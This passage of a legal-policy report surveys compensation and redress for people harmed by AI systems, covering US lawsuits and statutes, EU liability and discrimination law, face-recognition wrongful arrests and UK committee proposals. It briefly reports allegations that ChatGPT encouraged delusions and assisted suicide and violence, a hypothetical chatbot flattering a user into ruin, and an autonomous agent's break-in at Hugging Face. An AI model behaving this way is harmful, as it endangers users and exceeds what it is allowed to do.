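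A court can also protect someone before the main dispute is over. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. The order provided no money or care, but it came within days and addressed the danger she feared most.

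### The lawsuits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The main accusation is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states say OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, citing the break-in at Hugging Face.

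The deception theory lets the states try to prove that OpenAI's safety claims were false without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular person's illness, which is one of the difficulties in the private cases. But consumer statutes mostly provide for court orders, penalties and sometimes refunds, and penalties generally go to the state rather than to the injured person.

According to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026), the eight states demand strong safeguards. The Florida Attorney General's complaint, filed in June, relies on the state's consumer statute and on common law (law developed by judges). The consumer statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, so winning under it alone would be unlikely to pay for anyone's therapy.

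A settlement can go further than a judgment, because the parties can agree on almost anything. The states suing OpenAI have reason to hope for a large one. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety on social media. The attorneys general could insist that OpenAI fund counselling for injured users, but that would be up to them.

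### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury has set damages in a case involving a driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with its Autopilot system on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The claimants argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla had not warned drivers properly. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

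| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million |
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million |
| Tesla's 33% share of this compensation | about $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla owes | about $243 million |

More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages. Tesla does not have to cover McGee's share of the damages, whereas a manufacturer sued under the new EU directive would.

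In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal, and an appeals court could still reduce or cancel the award.

### Statutes that name a remedy

#### Intimate images

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. If a platform ignores a request, the person who made it cannot sue under the Act.

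The Act also makes publishing these images a crime, and a court that convicts someone must order restitution to the victim. In American criminal law, restitution covers repayment of a victim's losses, which human rights lawyers would call compensation. The federal provision that the Act adopts expressly includes psychiatric and psychological care, therapy and rehabilitation in those losses. This is one of the clearest references to rehabilitation in any American law on AI harm. But restitution requires a conviction, and it comes from the offender, who may have little money, rather than from the company whose software made the image.

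Digital rights groups object mainly to the removal procedure. They argue that a platform with 48 hours to decide will delete lawful material to be safe, and that the Act gives the person who posted it no right to challenge a removal. Leaving a real violation online does severe enough harm to justify fast removal, but a right to have wrongly removed material restored would place little burden on victims.

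The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people who make or share sexual deepfakes, realistic images or videos generated with AI. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, and the House of Representatives still has to vote on it. Victims could claim $150,000 without proving the amount of their loss, or $250,000 if the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Free speech advocates worry that these sums could deter satire. For many victims, the bigger difficulty would be identifying an anonymous offender who can pay.

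#### Companion chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, such as referring the user to a crisis line. If they know a user is a minor, they must also, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human.

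Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, their lawyer's fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Actual damages could include the cost of therapy. The claimant must still connect the injury to a specific breach, which may be hard if the operator had a crisis procedure that did not work well. Industry groups said the bill defined companion chatbots too broadly, while some children's organisations withdrew their support because they thought late amendments had made it too weak.

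Another California law that took effect in January 2026 bars companies from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and fault on other grounds.

### Proposals for new rights to sue

#### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle the dispute from *Garcia* by defining AI systems as products in federal law. The bill would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings, and it would bar companies from using their terms of service to avoid liability. Its definition of harm includes financial, reputational and psychological harm, which makes it broader than the list in the EU's product liability directive. The mortgage applicant might be able to use it against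 the maker of a defective scoring system.

Critics say the bill would expose developers to lawsuits over uses they cannot control, and that small companies would suffer most. They also raise the First Amendment, because a federal statute cannot remove constitutional protection from a chatbot's output if courts decide that it is speech. The objection about control has some force for a general model that other businesses adapt, but less where a company runs the chatbot itself and can see how it is being used.

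#### The CLAIM Act

AI agents can injure people who never agreed to any terms of service. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the CLAIM Act. It is meant to clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and to make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

If the user who instructed the agent is more to blame than the developer, that is a good reason to let the developer recover part of the cost from the user, but a weak reason to make the victim find the user first. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a rival framework the same day, aimed at catastrophic risks. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators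 from both parties also want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

#### New Jersey's fixed sums

A New Jersey bill, A5607, would make AI companies pay $5,000 for each violation. In November 2026 it still needed the Appropriations Committee's approval, according to *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, a report by the privacy organisation EPIC. EPIC supports the bill because it believes the major chatbot providers have put profit before safety. A critic quoted in the report warns of "outsized litigation exposure".

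Fixed sums help people whose harm is real but hard to price, and they make small cases worth a lawyer's time. But the total can grow out of proportion to the harm. An Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans sets damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle, which scanned its workers' fingerprints, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The next year the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans. New Jersey could avoid the problem by counting violations per person rather than per message. But $5,000 would cover little of the cost of years of treatment, so a fixed sum works better as a minimum than as a substitute for actual damages.

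### Could federal law override the states?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to draft a federal law overriding state laws that conflict with his policy, except those that protect children.

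An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the states have continued to act, as the October lawsuits and the New Jersey bill show. Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. This argument is stronger against state design requirements than against state compensation rules, because companies that sell cars or medicines nationwide already face different liability laws in each state.

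If a federal law overrode state law, the effect on injured people would depend on its wording. A law that overrode only statutes written for AI might leave negligence and product liability claims like the Raines' intact, but could cancel parts of California's chatbot law. A broader law could block those claims too. The AI LEAD Act instead sets a federal minimum and lets states give people stronger protection.

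## Which injuries fall between the regimes?

People are most likely to have no claim when an AI system misjudged them on accurate data, without discriminating against them or making them ill. Each body of law protects particular interests, such as health, privacy or liberty, and even a large loss outside them may bring no compensation.

Three cases show the gaps: the mortgage applicant with the wrong score, a teenager who develops a psychiatric illness after months of talking to a chatbot, and a man police jail because of a false face-recognition match. The table gives the main claim for each.

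| Person | Whom they can sue | What they must prove | Losses that count | Is treatment paid for? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant, EU | Bank or credit agency | A breach of the GDPR, damage and a causal link | Extra interest, distress | Only if the breach made it necessary | National law (three years in Germany) |
| Loan applicant, US | Credit agency | A false entry and at least negligence | Extra interest and, in many courts, distress | Only as part of her actual losses | Two years from discovery, at most five from the violation |
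| Teenager, EU | Chatbot company | A defect, a medically recognised illness and a causal link | Treatment, lost earnings; suffering if national law allows | Yes, in money | Three years from knowledge, normally at most ten from release |
| Teenager, US | Chatbot company | Negligence or a defect, and a causal link; in some states also a physical injury | Treatment, lost earnings, suffering | Yes, in money, including future care | State law (two years in California, paused until age 18) |
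| Jailed man, EU | The state | Unlawful detention, or a breach of police data rules | Lost pay, legal costs, distress | If the detention or breach made it necessary | National law |
| Jailed man, US | The officer, and sometimes the city | No probable cause, and a clearly established right | Lost pay, medical costs, suffering | Yes, in money | State law (one year in Kentucky, three in Michigan) |

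The teenager's EU claim assumes that her version of the chatbot reached the market after 8 December 2026.

### The loan applicant and discrimination law

The claims open to the applicant depend on why her score was wrong. She can use those in the table if her file contained a debt she never owed. If the system marked her down for her sex or ethnic origin, she can use discrimination law, even if every entry in her file was correct. EU directives forbid discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin in services offered to the public, including loans. The EU's equality directives cover discrimination based on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work, so a borrower has to rely on national law for these.

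In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal decided the case of a man whom a lender had refused credit for an online purchase. The lender had scored him on his sex, age, first language and place of residence, without assessing his own finances. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine, but it had no power to award him compensation, which he would have had to seek in court.

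The applicant does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. A neutral criterion, such as a postcode, is unlawful if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and the bank cannot justify it. She may not have to belong to the group herself. In *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), an electricity company had hung meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The CJEU held that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could rely on the directive.

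Scoring systems can make it hard to say what equal treatment requires. Johari points out that when borrowers in one group default more often on average, a system cannot satisfy all the usual measures of fairness at once. If a given score means the same risk of default for everyone, the system will ordinarily refuse a larger share of the borrowers who would have repaid in that group than in others. An applicant could cite those refusals, and the bank could respond that its scores are accurate. The directives don't specify which measure applies, so a court would have to decide whether the bank's reasons justified the disadvantage.

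#### What discrimination law pays

The EU directive on sex discrimination in services requires compensation or reparation that is dissuasive and proportionate to the damage, with no ceiling fixed in advance. The GDPR does not allow damages to be set for deterrence. The racial equality directive requires only effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, which may include compensation.

A company also cannot always pay to avoid a finding against it. In *Braathens Regional Aviation* (C-30/19, 2021), an airline offered to pay a passenger the full sum he claimed for ethnic discrimination, but denied discriminating. The CJEU held that he must still be able to have a court decide whether discrimination had occurred. In human rights terms, he was entitled to pursue satisfaction as well as compensation.

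The United Kingdom has the most detailed guidance on amounts. Its employment tribunals use three ranges for injury to feelings, called the Vento bands after a 2002 case, and other courts use them in claims about services. For claims in the year to April 2026 they were:

- **Less serious cases**, such as a single incident: £1,200 to £12,100.
- **Serious cases:** £12,100 to £36,400.
- **The most serious cases**, such as a long campaign of harassment: £36,400 to £60,700.

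Tribunal leaders adjusted the bands for inflation, with effect for claims from 6 April 2026, according to Employment Cases Update's *New Vento bands from 6 April 2026* (2026). Even the lowest band compares well with the €500 that Germany's highest civil court approved for a wrongful SCHUFA entry. A tribunal can also compensate a psychiatric injury, including the cost of therapy. The applicant would have to act quickly, because a claim against a lender must normally be brought within six months.

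In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers discrimination in lending, including by age. A borrower has five years to claim her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Employment law is less generous in some respects. The older applicant whom a hiring tool ranked lower could recover lost wages under the federal age discrimination statute, doubled if the violation was wilful, but courts generally award nothing for distress.

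### The teenager with a psychiatric illness

The teenager's claim does not require a data breach or a protected characteristic. In the EU it depends on a diagnosis, but in the United States a diagnosis may not be enough. Florida, for example, generally does not allow negligence claims for psychological harm without a physical impact. A teenager who survives with severe depression but no physical injury could therefore have a weaker claim there than the parents of a teenager who died.

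Her age also affects the amount. She has no wages to lose yet, so experts have to estimate how the illness will affect her schooling and her adult earnings. They also have to estimate the cost of treating an illness whose course nobody can predict.

Many American states pause the time limit for suing until a child turns 18. But in many states the claim for the child's medical bills belongs to the parents, and their time limit can keep running. A family that waits until the teenager is an adult could lose the claim for treatment costs while keeping the claim for her suffering. The EU directive lets each member state decide whether to pause the time limit for a child.

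### The man jailed on a false match

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone detained unlawfully a right to compensation. However, police can lawfully arrest the wrong person if they have a reasonable suspicion. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will forbid police from relying solely on a system that identifies people from recorded images when they make a decision that harms someone. This should make an arrest based only on a match easier to challenge.

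Some countries pay even if the detention was lawful. Germany generally compensates people held in pre-trial detention if a court acquits them or prosecutors drop the case for lack of evidence. In 2020 it set the rate for non-material damage at €75 per day, so a man held for two days would receive €150, plus any proven financial losses. If prosecutors drop his case, he has only a month after formal notice to apply.

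#### Settlements in Detroit

Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union have counted at least 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after relying on face recognition. The main route to redress for such arrests is Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights.

The best-known case is that of Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, and held him for 30 hours, according to Metro Times. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that he at first wanted only an apology and a change in policy. He sued after getting neither, and reaching a settlement took more than three years. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting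 suspect* (White, 2024).

The settlement's other terms may matter more. According to the ACLU of Michigan, they ban arrests based solely on face-recognition results or on a photo lineup that directly follows a face-recognition search. They also require training for officers and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used the technology to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. In reparation terms, Williams received compensation and unusually strong guarantees of non-repetition. The ACLU's list of main terms includes no counselling, although he said his daughters still cried about the arrest years later.

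The size of a settlement can have little to do with how long the person was jailed. Detroit police jailed Michael Oliver for more than two days on another false match, and he settled for $110,000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*.

#### Why one claimant lost and another can proceed

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and she has so far won nothing. A face-recognition search had produced 73 candidates, which an analyst narrowed down to her. The victim then picked an eight-year-old photo of her from a lineup. The detective realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, but Woodruff was held until that evening and then went to hospital with contractions.

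The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) explains why Woodruff lost. A valid arrest warrant is generally a complete defence, so she had to show that the detective had lied or left out important facts, either deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The detective had not known about the pregnancy, and failing to investigate further was not enough. The judge called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but did not decide whether the face search had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff's lawyer had declined to adopt that argument. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling, and Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

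Alain Vizcay Osorio has done better so far. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let his case against a detective proceed, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated an already clearly established right.

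The lineup is probably the most important difference between the two cases, though they are also at different stages, since Osorio has yet to prove his allegations. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told Michigan Public that software tends to find someone who looks like the suspect, so a witness will predictably choose that person. If he is right, a lineup held after a face search adds little evidence of guilt but can still defeat an innocent person's claim.

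Suing the city is harder than it may seem because a city is liable only if its own policy, custom or inadequate training caused the violation. In a case against police in Reno, Nevada, the arresting officer testified that the arrest should never have happened, according to Biometric Update. Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the city's liability still depends on how it trained its officers.

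#### Losses and treatment

Someone who wins under Section 1983 can recover medical costs, lost wages and compensation for past and future suffering (Nahmod Law, 2018). Robert Dillon, whom Florida police wrongly accused of trying to lure a child, also seeks compensation for his bond costs, defence fees and damaged reputation (Law Commentary, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*).

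Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Her complaint says that her panic attacks and anxiety persist despite treatment. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that the police chief apologised to the community but not to her. Her lawyers asked for a statement that she had no part in the fraud but have not received one. A jury could award her the cost of more therapy, but damages would not oblige the police to make that statement.

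### How claims combine

One person can usually rely on several laws at once. Neither the GDPR nor the EU's product liability directive prevents claims under the other, and the directive does not prevent claims based on fault or contract either. If the company behind the teenager's chatbot had also shared her health data unlawfully, she could sue over her illness under product liability law and over the disclosure under Article 82 of the GDPR.

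She cannot collect twice for the same loss. If her therapy costs €12,000 and the company pays for it under product liability law, she can use the data protection claim only to recover for other harm, such as her distress at the disclosure. The same rule applies when there are several defendants, so whatever the bank pays towards the applicant's loss reduces what the credit agency owes her.

Overlap is harder to spot in awards for suffering. In *Prison Service v Salmon* (2001), a British appeal tribunal accepted that a victim of discrimination can receive separate sums for injury to feelings and for psychiatric illness, but warned tribunals to check that the two sums do not compensate the same distress. American courts likewise compensate the same loss only once, even if a jury finds the defendant liable for both negligence and a defective product.

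Different claims can cover different periods in jail. The US Supreme Court held in *Wallace v. Kato* (2007) that damages for false arrest stop once a court formally takes over the detention, as Prison Legal News explains. To recover damages for later months in jail, a person needs another claim, usually malicious prosecution. The time limit for a false arrest claim also starts when the court takes over, according to Law Officer, so it can expire while the criminal case is still going on.

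Combining claims can also complicate a lawsuit. Oliver sued in state court for constitutional violations, discrimination and negligence. Detroit moved the case to federal court, where the judge kept the constitutional claims and sent the others back to state court, partly because they required different proof. Oliver then had two cases to pursue over the same arrest.

### Who has no claim

A claim under data protection law needs a breach, one under product liability law needs a listed kind of damage, and one under discrimination law needs a protected characteristic. Some people with real losses can show none of these.

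Suppose the mortgage applicant is a freelancer, and the bank's model underestimates how reliably freelancers repay. Her data is accurate, a loan officer really reviews the refusal, and the bank explains it properly. If she pays half a percentage point more for a €300,000 loan elsewhere, she loses about €1,500 in the first year. Freelancing is not a protected characteristic under the EU directives, and she is not ill. She probably has no claim in the EU, and her position in the United States is little better.

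If many banks use the same model, it may repeat a mistake about an applicant wherever she applies, whereas someone misjudged by one loan officer can try another bank. This weakens the otherwise fair objection that loan officers misjudged people long before AI and that nobody has a general right to a loan. The risk of repeated mistakes is a better argument for giving the applicant a fresh assessment by other means than for making every bank pay damages for an inaccurate prediction.

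Other people can also fall outside all these laws:

- **Users who lose money but not their health.** A man who spends his savings on a worthless invention because a chatbot praised it has suffered pure economic loss. In the United States he might have a claim if the company advertised the chatbot deceptively.
- **Relatives.** A Section 1983 claim generally belongs to the person whose rights the police violated, so Williams's daughters would have had no such claim for the distress of watching his arrest.
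- **Companies.** A small company that a scoring system wrongly refuses a loan cannot claim under the GDPR or the product liability directive, because both protect only individuals.
- **Groups and society as a whole.** The Mozilla Foundation welcomed the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since abandoned, because it would have extended to discrimination and invasions of privacy, but noted that it left out harm to groups and to society.

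## What keeps people from obtaining a remedy?

Many people harmed by AI systems receive nothing, including some who have a good legal claim. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what followed 1,060 incidents. These were all the complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a public database that volunteers compile mainly from news reports.

To develop their categories, the researchers selected 671 incidents that had led to something tangible, such as a refund or a redesign, and analysed a random 200 of them. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to classify the full set. On a test sample of 200 incidents, the model's labels matched those of human coders 87% of the time for what had happened and 79% for who had done it.

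| Category | Share of incidents | What it includes (number of incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 54% | Statements by those responsible (541), public outcry (95) |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigations (357), legal action (176) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines, criminal charges and dismissals (114), compensation (65) |
| Reform | 28% | Removed content and recalls (121), design changes (112), new laws or policies (79), discontinued products (47) |

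Those responsible made a statement in about half of the incidents, but compensation followed in only 6%. The "remedy" category includes fines, which usually go to the state. None of the categories covers medical care, counselling or other support, so the study does not estimate how often people received rehabilitation.

The 6% also doesn't measure the share of injured people who were paid. Some incidents, such as the outcry over a racially biased photo filter, involved no obvious individual loss, while a single settlement can pay thousands of people. News reports over-represent dramatic cases and miss confidential payments. Lawsuits also take years. Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death is in the database, but she settled it more than a year after the cut-off.

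Because compensation is so rare, a small rate of classification error could also distort the count. If the model wrongly found compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 cases would be mistakes. The study is good evidence that payment is uncommon after incidents that reach the press, but the exact figure is uncertain.

### Finding out that AI was involved

People rarely challenge an AI system they do not know about. In a June 2026 debate in the House of Lords, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the opening speaker complained that AI was rejecting young job applicants without their knowledge.

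UK law requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that software makes alone. Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, pointed out in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) that people have no matching right to know when AI informs a human decision. If a fraud model put someone's file at the top of a caseworker's pile, that person might never learn that the model existed.

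Mary-Ann Stephenson, the chair of Britain's equality commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that British police search a national database with face recognition software whose false-match rate reached 9.9% for Black women in a Home Office evaluation (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). According to Lefley, police do not have to tell a suspect that they used the software. A Black woman arrested after a false match could therefore have a strong discrimination claim but no reason to suspect that she has one.

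Someone who knows that an AI system caused the harm may still not know how to get it put right. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because face-recognition software failed to recognise him. He knew the cause but struggled to find anyone who could fix it. A right to an explanation would not have solved this, because he needed a person with the authority to restore his account.

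### Proving the cause

A claimant must usually show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. This is harder with AI systems because the same input may produce different outputs, and nobody may be able to explain why a system produced a particular result.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers, nevertheless concluded in July 2026 that English law can deal with harm caused by AI. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports the panel's view that courts may ask whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage, even if the damage might have happened anyway. The panel also pointed to *Fairchild* (2002), in which workers with an asbestos-related cancer could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords let them recover damages from employers who had materially increased their risk.

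Material contribution suits the man whose delusions a chatbot reinforced, because a mental illness can have several causes that build on each other. It suits the mortgage applicant less well, because her loss depends on whether the bank would have lent to her without the error. The panel's statement does not bind the courts, so both claimants would be taking a risk by relying on it. The EU's new product liability rules offer more certainty by letting a court presume the causal link in some cases, but only for the injuries they cover.

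### Several companies, one injured person

AI supply chains make it harder to find out who caused an error. Hopkins and colleagues explain that one company's output often becomes another's input or training data. Different inputs can also produce the same output, so an investigator cannot always trace a bad result to its source.

To recourse, repair and reparation they add prevention as a fourth response to harm. In the mortgage example, a different company may control each of these:

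- **Recourse:** the bank can set the score aside today and assess the applicant by other means.
- **Repair:** only the credit agency can correct its own file, and only the software company can correct the scoring program.
- **Reparation:** the company that the law holds liable has to pay, which may be none of them.
- **Prevention:** the fault may lie in a model from a developer with whom the bank has no contract.

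The bank could therefore be willing to help but unable to correct the score. Hopkins and colleagues note that large business customers can pressure their suppliers, but an individual applicant has little such influence.

Article 82(4) of the GDPR, like the product liability directive, lets an injured person claim full compensation from any organisation that shares responsibility for damage from the same data processing, so she does not have to divide the blame among them. But she still has to show that the organisation she sues was responsible for some of the damage, and she may not know enough about the supply chain to identify one that was.

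### Contract terms and insurance

Companies that build and use AI systems mostly decide by contract which of them will bear a loss. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* lists the usual terms, including limits on liability and indemnities (promises to cover another company's losses). These terms do not ordinarily remove an injured person's own claim, but they can leave the cost with a small company that cannot afford it.

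The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often in a worse position to identify risks. Negligence law may not correct this imbalance. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce considers liability for foreseeable harm more likely to fall on careless users or the developers of narrowly targeted applications.

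The committee's principle that responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm seems right, but it will make different companies responsible in different cases. There is a case for making the organization that uses a system pay, since a bank, for example, knows what it is using a score for and can decide whether a loan officer checks it. But a hospital cannot discover a flaw that the developer has not disclosed.

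Insurance may not cover harm caused by AI systems. Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude many AI-related liabilities because the insurers could not quantify the risk. She warned that if a public body buys a system from an uninsured company, taxpayers could end up paying for the company's mistakes.

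Companies also use contract terms directly against the injured person. In September 2025 a Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration, a private procedure used instead of court, over harm to her teenage son. She said the company relied on terms he had accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. The company denied having claimed that this limit applied to her case. In the UK, a business cannot use its terms to exclude or limit liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

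### Costs and time limits

Even a strong claim may not be worth bringing if the award would be small. A €500 award, like the one over a wrongful SCHUFA entry, could cost more than that to win. In England, the winner of a small claim, generally one worth up to £10,000, usually still has to pay their own lawyer. American lawyers often work for a share of the award, which makes a lawsuit over a death affordable but gives them little reason to take a case worth $1,000.

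Even a claim with broad public importance may depend on outside money. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Uber Eats driver could not have afforded to go to court without her commission's support. Claims against public authorities face similar problems. As of December 2025, Lefley knew of only one British court case on police use of face recognition, and attributed this to the time and money such cases require.

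Time limits add to the difficulty because an injured person may learn late that an AI system was involved. In England, anyone who wants a court to review a public authority's decision must apply promptly, and at most three months after the grounds for the claim arose. An authority can take up to three months to answer a complex request for personal data, so someone who waits for the answer before suing could miss the deadline. The court can extend the deadline, but only if the applicant shows a good reason for the delay.

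### What the UK committee proposed

In its September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that gaps between regulators will leave some people with no redress (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). It called for an AI bill that would also give full effect to the Council of Europe's AI convention.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) makes several recommendations that address the first obstacles to obtaining a remedy. Organisations would have to say when they use an AI system that significantly affects people and give "a full and comprehensible explanation" of what they use it for. Every company in the supply chain would have to check high-risk systems for dangers to human rights, with duties that depend on its role. A single independent body would be the central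 contact point for concerns about AI and could punish companies that break the rules.

A central contact point would help people like the Uber Eats driver, who did not know where to turn. It would do less for someone who needs money, unless it could also order compensation or help pay for a lawsuit. Many of the other proposals, such as bans and prior approval, are meant to prevent harm. Lefley considers prevention much better than relying on complaints afterwards. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, agree that prevention is essential but argue that AI regulation has focused on it too heavily and also needs effective redress. Their argument is hard to dismiss because no regulator will prevent every error.

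The Jurisdiction Taskforce asked how a judge would decide an AI case under existing law. The committee also considered whether people can discover that they have a case and find someone to hear it. Their conclusions appear to conflict, but both could be right, since English law could be adequate for deciding these cases even if very few injured people ever reach a judge.

The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, but it had not replied by 1 December, when campaigners published Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

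### Suing as a group

Small claims become worth bringing when one organisation combines thousands of them. The EU's Directive 2020/1828, in force in national law since June 2023, requires member states to let approved organisations bring representative actions for consumers. If a business breaks one of the EU laws listed in the directive, which include the GDPR, these organisations can seek an order to stop the practice, or redress such as compensation or a refund.

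This directive protects consumers against businesses, so it could help the mortgage applicant but not the mother, whose dispute is with a welfare agency, or the older job applicant whom a hiring tool ranked lower. Each country can decide whether people have to sign up for a claim or are included unless they opt out. Having to sign up is a significant barrier when each person stands to gain perhaps €100.

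The Netherlands has a broader law, the WAMCA, which took effect in January 2020. It covers disputes in any area of law, including those with public authorities, and generally includes everyone affected in the Netherlands unless they opt out. The court checks that the organisation bringing the claim has proper governance, enough money and enough support from the people it represents.

These checks protect injured people from organisations that mainly want to make money from their claims, but they can take years. In August 2020 a foundation called The Privacy Collective sued Oracle and Salesforce over online tracking. A court in Amsterdam rejected the case in December 2021 because the foundation had not shown enough support, and an appeal court revived it in June 2024. By then, almost four years had passed without a decision on whether the companies had broken the law.

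It is also disputed whether the Dutch opt-out system is compatible with the GDPR. Article 80 lets organisations claim compensation on behalf of people who have authorised them, but its provision for lawsuits without authorisation does not mention compensation. In 2025, in a case against Amazon, a Rotterdam court asked the CJEU to rule on the question.

Group claims work best when everyone has suffered much the same loss. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer campaigner sought compensation for about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked, and suggested £750 each. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim because the data protection law of the time required proof of what each person had suffered. The cost of therapy is even harder to calculate for a group, because one user may need six sessions and another ten years of care. A group action could still establish that a chatbot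 was defective. Each user would then have to prove only that the defect caused their illness and how much their treatment costs.

### Equality bodies and ombudsmen

Equality bodies are public institutions that help victims of discrimination, and some can investigate without waiting for a complaint. That power is useful in AI cases, where bias may be visible only across thousands of decisions. The Council of Europe's 2026 tool for finding algorithmic discrimination could make such bias easier to detect, but detecting it does not in itself compensate anyone. Two EU directives from 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies' independence, resources and powers, but let each country decide whether the bodies' decisions are binding.

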